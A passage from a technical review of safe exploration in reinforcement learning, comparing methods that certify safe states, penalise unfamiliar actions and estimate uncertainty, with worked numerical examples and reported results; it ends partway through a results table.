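Deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel instead compute a lower bound on the probability of return, by penalizing the agent for its uncertainty about each move, and require that bound to be at least $\delta$. This rules out some acceptable policies but never admits an unacceptable one, as long as the agent's initial beliefs are sound. Their program handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells. The agent can still use an optimistic exploration bonus,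 like that of R-max, to choose among the policies that pass.

### Certifying the next state

To enter a new place safely, a robot has to know something about it beforehand. Smoothness is one source of this knowledge. If the ground here is almost level and slopes change gradually, the ground one metre away can't be very steep. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) used this idea in SafeOpt to tune systems without trying dangerous settings, and Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extended the idea in SafeMDP to agents that have to travel. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) explain in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that SafeOpt can jump to any setting it has certified as safe, whereas a robot also needs a safe path into each new state and a safe path out again.

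These methods work with a safety score, where higher is safer and $h$ is the lowest acceptable value. The constant $L$ is the most that the score can change per unit of distance. A program admits a new state $s$ if some certified state $s'$ satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

where $l(s')$ is the lowest score at $s'$ that is still plausible given the measurements. Suppose this lower bound is 0.8, $L$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 0.3. The condition becomes $0.8 - 0.5d \ge 0.3$, so every state within a distance of 1.0 passes. If the robot travels 1.0 to the east and finds a lower bound of 0.6 there, the new radius is $(0.6 - 0.3)/0.5 = 0.6$, and the boundary moves out to 1.6. If it finds a lower bound of 0.3, the radius is zero and that point certifies nothing further.

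The safety proof proceeds one state at a time, starting from states assumed to be safe. The true score at a new state is at least the true score at its certified neighbour minus $L$ times the distance between them, and the neighbour's true score is at least its lower bound. So a state that passes the test is safe unless a confidence bound is wrong, which happens with a small probability that the user sets.

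The method is reliable only if $L$ is not set too low. If its true value in the example is 1.0 instead of 0.5, the score at a distance of 1.0 could be as low as −0.2, far below the limit, even though the program has certified that place as safe. Setting $L$ high to be safe restricts exploration, because $L$ has to cover the steepest change anywhere on the map. With $L$ at 1.0, the radius shrinks to 0.5. If the cells of the map are 1.0 apart, the robot can't certify even the next cell, so a single cliff stops exploration everywhere on the map. Murali and colleagues suggest separate constants for different parts of the map as future work.

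A state with no relevant measurements starts with a lower safety bound of minus infinity and an upper bound of plus infinity. The program certifies states as safe by their lower bounds and uses the upper bounds to list states that might yet prove safe. Among the certified states that border a possibly safe one, the robot goes to the state where its uncertainty is greatest. The program can therefore treat a never-visited state as high-risk when deciding whether to enter it and as low-risk when deciding whether to investigate it.

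Earlier versions estimated the score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies an average and an uncertainty for every input. Its computing cost grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the work. The new method, CoLSafe-MDP, uses a weighted average of nearby measurements instead, and the cost of each update stays constant. The margin it subtracts to get a lower bound is

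$$\beta = L\lambda + \text{a noise term that shrinks with more data}$$

where $\lambda$ is the radius within which measurements count as nearby. With the settings that Murali and colleagues used on a grid of 400 cells, the margin works out at 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It can never fall below 0.08, because measurements taken next door are never a perfect guide to the cell itself.

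CoLSafe-MDP was also tested on a simulated rover exploring a 40 by 40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe and made up a sixth of the map. It finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computation without entering an unsafe cell. SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds and entered one. The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states against 674 for SNO-MDP, but a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so either the count or the stated grid size must be wrong. The difference in speed doesn't depend on the count. But CoLSafe-MDP expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more steps, which may matter more to a real rover than computing time.

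### Caution in the world, optimism in the model

Certifying states one by one is impractical for a machine with dozens of continuous measurements. Several recent methods instead learn a world model, a simulator fitted to the agent's own data, and use the model's uncertainty to decide how far to trust it.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe one called SOOPER. It starts with a prior policy that is safe but unambitious, trained in a simulator or on stored data. During a real episode, the agent may take its own action only if

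$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $d$ is the budget for the episode, and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action now and following the prior policy afterwards. The factor $\gamma^t$ discounts later costs. $Q$ includes a penalty for every step where the world model is uncertain. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 4, and the discounted estimate is 5. The total is 9, so the agent may take the action. If the action leads somewhere unfamiliar and the penalty adds 2, the total is 11, which is over budget, and the prior policy takes over.

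The agent practises its own policy inside the world model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends when this rule would have switched to the prior policy, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, although the same uncertainty counts against an action in the real world.

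Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those used to train the prior policy. It stayed within its safety limit throughout learning on all five and matched or beat every other method that also stayed within the limit. They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice the prior policy's reward without exceeding the limit.

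SOOPER's guarantee covers the expected cost of an episode, so a single collision doesn't necessarily break it. The guarantee also assumes that from every state, the prior policy is at least as safe as the best policy that respects the cost limit. SOOPER therefore still relies on an assumption about never-visited states, because the prior policy must be this safe even in states it would never have entered by itself.

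*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the uncertainty penalty with a set of $M$ sampled dynamics models. All of them are plausible at the outset, and the method trims them as data come in. A policy is acceptable only if its expected cost stays within a slightly tightened limit under every model. If at least one model is close to the true dynamics, the policy is also safe in the real environment.

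If each sample has a chance $p$ of being close enough, the chance that all $M$ samples miss is $(1-p)^M$. When $p$ is 0.01, the program needs 299 samples for 95 per cent confidence that at least one is close enough. But $p$ shrinks exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state. If $p$ is 0.1 for one variable, it is one in a million for six, and the program needs about 3 million samples. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer are enough in practice, though the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

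Their comparisons support Moldovan and Abbeel's warning about average worlds. On two simulated tasks, the full method stayed within the limit, while a version that checked the limit only in the average model exceeded it. On a real race car, a version that used the average cost estimate had higher costs during training than the one that checked every estimate, though the car experiment had only three training runs.

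The method requires each policy to pass through enough uncertainty for the agent to learn something, and learning stops when no acceptable policy does. At that point, the theorem guarantees a nearly optimal policy only among those that the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. The agent cannot reach a better policy if unsafe policies separate it from the starting ones.

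Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, apply the high default most literally. Their system, Dyna-SAuR, trains a filter that replaces a dangerous action with the nearest one it considers safe. The filter trains entirely inside the world model. It earns 1 for each step on which the robot is safe and the model's uncertainty is low, and $-1/(1-\gamma)$ when either condition fails, which ends the run. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 the penalty is 100, whether the robot has fallen over or has merely reached a state that the model predicts poorly. A run that ends after $T$ steps scores

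$$\frac{1 - 2\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

which is about −81 for 10 steps and +90 for 300. A filter could earn a high score by forbidding nearly everything, so the training also penalises it for being restrictive. New data then extend the region where the model is reliable, and the next filter can allow more.

In one test, a cart had to balance a pole while travelling to a goal at the edge of its permitted range. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On this task and on a simulated two-legged walker, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than each of the three methods it was compared with. The same model-based approach without the filter earned more reward on both tasks. Performance levelled off early on the walker, whose state has 17 variables. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the reliable region grows too slowly when there are many variables. The failure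 counts exclude the initial data the system needs to train its first filter.

### What each method has to know in advance

None of these methods starts from nothing.

| Method | What it needs at the start | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández | A safe baseline policy, and similar states that call for similar actions | No formal guarantee |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Sound beliefs about how the world might work | A chosen probability of being able to return |
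| Murali and colleagues | Safe starting states, known effects of every action, and a known $L$ | No unsafe state at any step, with high probability |
| Wendl and colleagues | A safe prior policy and smooth dynamics | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability |
| Vignola and colleagues | A rough model with a known error bound, and a policy that is safe throughout that range | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability |
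| Eisele and colleagues | Initial data and a definition of failure | No formal guarantee |

A better algorithm could not remove this need. A learner with no data might have to press one of two buttons, exactly one of which is fatal. It must choose the same way whichever button that is, so in at least one of the two cases its chance of dying is 50 per cent or more. If there are ten buttons and only one is harmless, the worst-case chance is at least 90 per cent. Looking at the buttons first helps only if the learner already knows something about how dangerous buttons look. Refusing to act doesn't avoid the problem, because doing nothing is also an action, and it is fatal for a helicopter in the air.

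Knowing a safe policy at the start allows much stronger guarantees. Efroni and colleagues' optimistic method allows total constraint violation to keep growing with the number of episodes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an agent that knows one strictly safe policy can, with high probability, keep its expected cost within the limit in every episode. The reward it loses while learning still grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

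"Strictly safe" means that the policy's expected cost is below the limit by some margin, which the agent needs to experiment. If the limit is 5 and the known policy costs 3, the agent has some room to try policies whose cost it is unsure of, but it has none if the known policy costs exactly 5. Liu and colleagues also considered an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists but not which one it is. Such an agent may exceed the limit while it searches, but the total excess stays below a fixed bound however many episodes follow.

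## Training a risk network to rate unseen actions as dangerous

Every method in the previous section needs a starting point, usually a safe policy or a safe region. Without one, a programmer can still train the network to give unseen actions a high risk estimate by default. Training adjusts a network's weights to minimize a number called the loss, so an extra term in the loss can raise the estimated risk of actions missing from the data.

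*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that ordinary training can leave a network giving high values to unfamiliar inputs "without any corrective signal". The survey deals with rewards, where the error to avoid is overestimation. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty that is large where data are scarce, and to choose actions using the reduced estimates. An agent trained this way can do well if the data cover what the best policy would do, even if they cover little else. A risk network needs the penalty added instead, so that it rates unseen actions as more dangerous.

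### Raising the risk of the policy's own actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a safety critic for an agent that has no safe policy and learns only from a signal that is 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. They adapted a method for rewards called conservative Q-learning and reversed its sign. Their loss is

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big]$$

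Here $Q$ is the estimated risk, $D$ is the replay buffer, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

- $-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q]$ raises the estimated risk of the actions that the current policy would choose in recorded states. The minus sign means that a higher estimate gives a smaller loss.
- $+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q]$ lowers the estimated risk of the actions that the agent really took in those states.
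- The squared error pulls the estimate for each recorded action towards the usual bootstrapped target.

If the estimates are in a table and the targets are held fixed, one can solve for the estimate that minimises this loss. With $\beta(a|s)$ for the share of the recorded actions in state $s$ that were action $a$, it is

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

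Suppose that in some state the recorded actions are 80 per cent braking and 20 per cent accelerating, while the current policy brakes 40 per cent of the time and accelerates 60 per cent. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the estimated risk of accelerating rises by 0.10 and that of braking falls by 0.025. Averaged over the current policy's actions, the estimate rises by 0.05. The critic is conservative in the sense that this average can never fall. The estimate for a single action can still be too low, as it is for braking here.

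For an action with no recorded examples, $\beta$ is zero, so there is no squared error to offset the upward push. If the policy proposes the action, the action's risk estimate rises until it reaches the cap of 1 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues put on the critic. Otherwise, the loss does not change the estimate.

When the agent acts, the program filters candidate actions much as Srinivasan and colleagues' SQRL does, but the threshold moves with the agent's recent record:

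$$(1-\gamma)(\chi - \text{recent failure rate})$$

where $\chi$ is the failure probability that the user permits. If the agent has recently failed more often than $\chi$, the threshold is negative and no probability can pass it. The program would then go on drawing actions forever, so in practice it stops after 100 and takes the one with the lowest estimate.

### The bound on failures and the failures that occurred

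Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each policy update is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{M - \Delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{where } M = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}$$

$\zeta$ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a limited sample. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much riskier the new policy's actions are. $M$ accounts for the change in the policy. It depends on $\delta$, which limits how far one update can move the policy, and $\epsilon_C$, the largest average difference in risk that the new policy's choices make in any state. If $\Delta$ is large enough to offset both $M$ and $\zeta$, the chance of failure stays below $\chi$.

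The paper's experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Nobody can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update, so the proof uses its worst possible value, 2, which makes $M$ about 28. $\Delta$ would have to be at least that large to cancel $M$, which is impossible because the critic never returns more than 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the experiments in this worst case.

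A further theorem shows that if the user tightens $\chi$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Failures grow at the same rate under Efroni and colleagues' optimistic method, so the high default has no theoretical advantage on this measure.

The experimental evidence is better. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car had to cross a maze with traps. In another two, a robot arm had to push a block, either without toppling it or without letting it leave a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The new critic cut the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with about as much reward or more. One of those methods, which used the disagreement among 20 critics in place of the penalty, also got close to zero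 failures but took longer.

A stricter $\chi$ led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with $\chi$ at zero there were "quite a few failures", which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. When they gave the car 1,000 examples already labelled safe or unsafe, it failed less often.

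Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 5, which is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which the strength of the penalty is decisive. Perhaps even the weakest penalty they tried was enough, or perhaps much of the safety came from always having many candidate actions to choose from.

### Penalising only the unfamiliar actions

An agent that learns from a fixed data set can't correct its critic by trying actions and failing. The penalty just described also raises the risk estimate for actions the policy is likely to select, even when the data contain plenty of evidence that they are harmless. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore try to identify unfamiliar actions first and penalise only those. Their critic estimates an expected total cost, which must stay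 within a limit $l$.

The method detects unfamiliar actions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action, given its state, into a short code and rebuilds the action from that code. Training also makes the codes of recorded actions resemble a standard bell curve. A new action counts as unfamiliar if its code differs from that curve by more than a set amount.

1. In each recorded state, the program samples several actions from the current policy and keeps the unfamiliar ones.
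2. The loss for the cost critic is the usual squared error minus $\alpha$ times the average estimated cost of those actions. The program increases $\alpha$ until that average reaches 1.5 times the limit.
3. When the reward critic bootstraps, it counts any next action with an estimated cost above the limit as worth zero. Rewards are never negative in this setting, so zero is the worst value there is.
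4. The policy learns to maximise the estimated reward, with the same zero for actions above the limit.

Xu and colleagues use the cost critic only for this yes-or-no decision because the penalty distorts its estimates. The critic is likely to overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, and the error spreads to familiar actions that resemble them. They tried training the policy directly on the distorted costs, but this did not work well. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports a similar bias in a safety filter.

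The target of 1.5 times the limit applies to the average estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, so some of them can still be rated below the limit. With a limit of 30, the average has to reach 45. If half of the unfamiliar actions have an estimated cost of 80 and the other half 10, the average is 45, and the policy may still use the actions rated 10.

Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ lifts every unfamiliar action to the limit or above. In a table, each update adds to the ordinary target

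$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\nu(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of the unfamiliar actions and $\beta$ is again the share in the data. An action that makes up half of the unfamiliar ones and 1 per cent of the recorded ones has a ratio of 50, so the penalty hits it hard. But the formula divides by $\beta$, and the theorem assumes that $\beta$ is above zero. The proof therefore covers actions that are rare in the data and leaves out those that are absent. In a table the absent ones would probably rise too, since no recorded outcome holds them down, but with a network that depends on what else the same weights have to fit.

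They also bound how much less reward the learned policy earns than the best safe one. That bound contains the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is almost 4 million when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the bound has little practical use.

In the experiments, three simulated robots had to move fast without straining their motors. Half of the two million recorded steps came from a safe policy with low rewards and half from an unsafe policy with high rewards. This mixture is hard for methods that keep the new policy close to the data, since a policy that resembles the data will be partly unsafe. The new method got higher rewards than those methods and kept motor strain within the limit. Strain was sometimes lower than it needed to be, because the detector had marked familiar actions as unfamiliar. Motor strain is a mild harm, and the limit applied to its average, so these results give little evidence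 about whether the method can prevent a single crash.

### Unseen actions are covered, unseen states are not

Both of these losses take their states from the data, and only the actions come from elsewhere. Because training uses no other states, Xu and colleagues write that "we do not care about out-of-distribution states". But a deployed robot may reach states that are not in the data.

Suppose a car's training data all come from dry roads. In a recorded state, the critic learns that braking is safe, and the penalty raises the estimated risk of a violent swerve that isn't in the data. Neither loss has a term for any action on an icy road. The network's risk estimate for braking on ice may well be low, since braking was safe in nearly every example, but it could also be high, depending on how the network generalises.

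Penalizing unseen actions is enough to keep an agent within the recorded states if the environment is deterministic and unchanged since the data was collected, and the agent starts in a recorded state. A recorded action in a recorded state then leads to the recorded next state, so the agent can leave the data only through an unseen action, which the penalty blocks. If chance affects outcomes, a familiar action can still lead somewhere new. Robots with continuous measurements have a further problem, because they are almost never in exactly a recorded state and small differences can add up over hundreds of steps.

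An agent that keeps learning can extend Bharadhwaj and colleagues' penalty to newly visited states. If the car survives its first seconds on ice, those states go into the replay buffer, and the penalty then applies to the actions the policy proposes there. The penalty doesn't cover the first visit, and an agent with a fixed data set can never extend it this way.

### Generating unfamiliar states

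Some methods from 2025 narrow this gap. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) penalises whole state-action pairs, so its loss includes some never-visited states.

The method first gives each recorded step a danger score, which is the largest cost from that step onward after multiplying each cost by 0.95 for every step of delay. With a collision cost of 1, a collision ten steps ahead gives a score of 0.60. Scores above 0.5 count as unsafe, so the 14 steps up to and including the collision are labeled unsafe.

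An autoencoder then learns to generate state-action pairs from a given danger score and the cost still to come in the episode. A classifier picks out the unsafe pairs. To get unfamiliar ones, the method uses input values slightly outside the range in the data and keeps the pairs with a high reconstruction error, for example higher than that of 95 per cent of the training data. While training the critics, the method pushes the average estimated cost of the unsafe and unfamiliar pairs above one threshold and their average estimated reward below another.

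On nine simulated tasks the method, called FASP, had an average cost of 0.08, where anything below 1 counts as safe. Constraints Penalized Q-learning averaged 2.70, though one task with a cost of 15.31 accounts for much of that. Constraints Penalized Q-learning exceeded the limit on four tasks and FASP on none. FASP's average reward was also higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.16.

Whether the penalty on unfamiliar pairs deserves the credit is unclear. Tao and colleagues list its importance among the questions their experiments should answer, but they don't report a version without it. They do report what happens when the warning distance changes:

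| Warning distance (steps) | CarCircle (reward / cost) | PointGoal2 (reward / cost) | AntVelocity (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 6 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

With only one step of warning, FASP exceeded the limit on all three tasks, so most of its safety there seems to come from detecting danger early in familiar situations.

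In another test, Tao and colleagues trained driving agents on smaller and smaller shares of the data. FASP stayed within its limit throughout, while an agent that imitated only the safe drives exceeded it when trained on a quarter of the data. This is closer to a test of never-visited states, but the missing states came from the same kind of driving as the remaining ones.

The method also depends on which unfamiliar states the autoencoder can produce when it is given a level of danger or cost higher than any in the data. An icy road differs from a dry one in more than danger and cost, and if the autoencoder was trained on dry roads, nothing in its training would lead it to produce an icy one. The proof that the penalty works has the same weakness as the proof by Xu and colleagues, because both assume that every state-action pair has some chance of appearing in the data.

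*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) presents a filter that learns to keep the system away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones, because the filter is unreliable in unfamiliar states. In the paper's tests, it maintained safety better than existing methods, with little loss of task performance. Such a filter can steer away from an unfamiliar state only if it recognises it as unfamiliar in time, and it helps less if the environment puts the robot there anyway.

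### Learning only from recorded actions

Another way to avoid the problem of rating unseen actions is to never evaluate them during training. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal et al., 2025) trains a barrier function this way. The function gives each state a safety value that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. A filter built on it changes the robot's intended action as little as possible while keeping the value from falling below zero.

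A state is as safe as its present distance from danger allows, or as the best next state the robot can reach, whichever is worse. As a formula,

$$B(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u B(x')\Big\}$$

where $\ell(x)$ measures the present distance from the failure states and $x'$ is the state that follows action $u$. The maximum is the difficulty, because it runs over all actions and most of them are not in the data. Averaging over the recorded actions avoids that, but then careless driving in the data makes a state look dangerous even if a good driver could easily have stayed safe.

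Expectile regression gives an answer between the average and the maximum. The average is the number that minimises the squared errors when errors in both directions count equally. An expectile counts errors in one direction more. If $\tau$ is 0.9, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best estimate moves up towards the highest recorded outcomes. Suppose one recorded action in ten led to a next state worth 1 and the other nine led to a state worth 0. The average is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. The expectile $m$ balances the weighted errors,

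$$0.1 \times 0.9\,(1-m) = 0.9 \times 0.1\,m$$

which gives $m = 0.5$. Tayal and colleagues prefer this to the highest recorded outcome because a single lucky result would otherwise decide the estimate.

High values mean safety here, so the method is deliberately optimistic about recorded actions. This is reasonable if the good outcome came from a better action, which the robot can choose again. But the calculation is the same if all ten outcomes came from one action and nine were bad by chance. The state then gets a value of 0.5, although the robot has only a one in ten chance of the good outcome. A high $\tau$ is therefore risky when outcomes depend heavily on chance.

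The main test was a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle. With V-OCBF, 98.3 per cent of episodes were safe, compared with 93.6 per cent for Tabbara and Sibai's filter and 48.9 per cent for a policy that imitated the data. Tayal and colleagues also trained a barrier function inside a learned model of the vehicle, using actions missing from the data. With that function, 94.6 per cent of episodes were safe, which is fairly direct evidence that avoiding those actions during training helps.

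The V-OCBF paper criticises filters like Tabbara and Sibai's for marking too many states as unsafe. But in one test, the measured safe region for Tabbara and Sibai's filter covered 90.9 per cent of the state space, close to V-OCBF's 92.6 per cent.

After training, the filter chooses a safe action by using a learned model to predict how each possible action, including those absent from the data, will change the barrier value. Training also sets no value for unseen states, so the barrier function returns whatever the network extrapolates there. The vehicle test could hardly reveal extrapolation errors, because few of the states the vehicle could meet were new. Its data came from 1,500 drives that started at random positions and headings throughout the area and steered at random.

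## The case for estimating ignorance separately from risk

The penalties in the previous section raise the risk estimate for an unfamiliar action, so nobody can tell whether an estimate of 0.8 comes from repeated failures or from the penalty. Many researchers therefore want an estimator to return both a risk estimate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is for lack of data.

### What a run of safe trials shows

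The simplest measure of support is a count. Suppose an agent has tried an action $n$ times without a failure. The observed failure rate is 0, but one safe trial hardly shows that an action is safe. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, so the estimated risk is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

With the threshold of 0.15 from the first section's worked example, the action passes after five safe trials, when the estimate is 1/7, or 0.143.

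A stricter approach asks how high the risk could plausibly be. If the true risk is $p$, the chance of $n$ safe trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The exact 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is 0.153 after 18 safe trials and 0.146 after 19, so the action now needs 19 trials instead of five. (The worked example also arrived at 19, but that was a coincidence, because its figure depended on the learning rate.)

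When $n$ is large, the bound is close to $3/n$, since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) presented this "rule of three" to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications, but only for more than 30 cases. For 20 trials, the rule gives 0.150, while the exact bound is 0.139.

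Laplace's rule gives the same estimate, 0.143, for an action that failed 142 times in 1,000 trials and for one that never failed in five. But the upper bound is about 0.16 for the first action and 0.45 for the second. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives 0.5 and the upper bound is 1, so both rules block an untried action at this threshold.

Laplace's rule assumes that every risk from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first trial. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much depends on such an assumption. Their example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent for medical imaging, which 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8 per cent. Laplace's rule gives 0.59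 per cent, and another standard prior for expressing ignorance gives half that. Starting from the old agent's record, Winkler and colleagues get 0.022 per cent. Laplace's assumption implies that, before the trial, there was a 50 per cent chance that the new agent would cause serious reactions in more than half of patients, which nobody would have believed of a contrast agent.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against building caution into a number that will enter further calculations. A newborn girl tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was about 2 per cent. Using the average rate they considered realistic, it was about 5 per cent. The cautious estimate of the test's error rate thus lowered the estimated risk to the girl.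 Similarly, a robot that overestimates how often its collision sensor gives false alarms could dismiss a real alarm. This is a good reason to keep risk and uncertainty separate until a decision has to be made.

### Measuring support when states never repeat

If a robot has no repeated states to count, it has to assume that what happened in similar states is informative about the present one. Methods differ in how they define similarity.

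A Gaussian process, the model behind SafeOpt, leaves that decision to the programmer, who chooses a formula for how strongly the values of two states are related at a given distance. With the most common formula, and an initial uncertainty of 1, one exact measurement at distance $d$ reduces the uncertainty to

$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}$$

where $\ell$ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which values stay similar. At a tenth of the length scale the uncertainty is 0.10, at one length scale it is 0.80, and at three it is almost back to 1. The estimate itself returns to an initial value that the programmer wrote down. A Gaussian process therefore has an explicit default, and it reports high uncertainty wherever it uses that default.

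All this depends on the length scale. Doubling it lowers an uncertainty of 0.80 to 0.47 without any new data. The formula uses the distance to the measurement but not its result, so a surprising result doesn't raise the uncertainty unless the program refits the length scale. The usual obstacle is the amount of computation required, which led Murali and colleagues to use a weighted average instead.

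Ensembles, such as ORAC's cost critics, use disagreement instead of distance. Where data are plentiful, the networks have to agree. Elsewhere each one extrapolates in its own way. ORAC subtracts this disagreement from the estimated cost in order to explore, but Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, add it:

$$Q_{UCB} = \text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation}$$

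They argue that cost estimates need more caution than reward estimates. Errors in the reward estimates do little harm as long as the actions are still ranked correctly, but underestimating a cost can lead to an unsafe policy.

Suppose five critics rate the risk of an action at 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02. Their mean is 0.02 and their standard deviation 0.006, so with $k = 2$ the cautious estimate is about 0.03. For another action they return 0.02, 0.30, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.12. The mean is 0.10, which would pass a threshold of 0.15. But the standard deviation is 0.107, so the cautious estimate is about 0.31 and the threshold blocks the action. (Dividing by four instead of five in the variance, as many programs do, gives 0.34.)

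The sum is useful for deciding whether to act, but it is again a single number. Five critics that all returned 0.31 would produce the same result, and further trials would probably not make that action acceptable. A program has to keep the mean and the spread separate to choose which action to investigate.

Guo and colleagues' agent stayed within its cost limit on all four simulated robots in their main comparison. It is hard to tell from those results how much the ensemble contributed, because the method also trained its cost critics with a penalty like those in the previous section and kept the policy close to the data.

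Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ensembles often need many members and tend to mix chance with ignorance. They also give an example of ignorance that more data would not remove. If a cautious operator always replaces a machine before it wears out, the records will contain almost nothing about running a worn machine, however long they are. Critics trained on the same records may then also agree on a wrong value.

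Dropout sampling produces varied estimates from a single network. The program runs the network several times, switching off a new random selection of its units each time, and measures the spread of the results. This avoids training several networks, but every decision takes several runs. The spread also depends on the share of units switched off, which the programmer picks, and it need not shrink as evidence accumulates. For example, ten trials with one failure and 1,000 trials with 100 failures have the same average loss, so training on either can produce much the same weights and the same spread if the programmer leaves the other settings alone. Counting the trials would show that the larger sample gives an estimate about ten times as precise.

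### Learning the amount of evidence

Evidential networks are meant to avoid repeated runs by returning the uncertainty as an output. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, designed a version for continuous quantities that needs neither sampling nor unfamiliar training examples. The network returns four numbers: a best guess $m$, the strength of evidence $\nu$ behind that guess, and two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe the noise in the data. The epistemic uncertainty is

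$$\sigma^2_{epi} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

If all goes well, $\nu$ behaves like a count, and doubling it halves this variance.

SEVI, Shithil and Liu's system, uses such a network as its safety critic. The network estimates the logarithm of the odds of failure, which can take any value, and SEVI converts $m$ back into a probability. Two copies of the critic rate each action, and SEVI uses the higher of the two risks and the higher of the two uncertainties. If either is above its threshold, a recovery policy learned from human demonstrations takes over.

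Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks and one real one. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling it, or carry a square nut to a peg. The real arm had to plug a USB connector into a slot without pressing too hard or touching parts of the motherboard. Each method trained five times in simulation and three times on the real arm, for three hours each time. The table shows the final success rate and the average number of unsafe events during training.

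| Method | Block (success / unsafe) | Nut (success / unsafe) | USB (success / unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, no safety filter | 67% / 270 | 52% / 450 | 71% / 56 |
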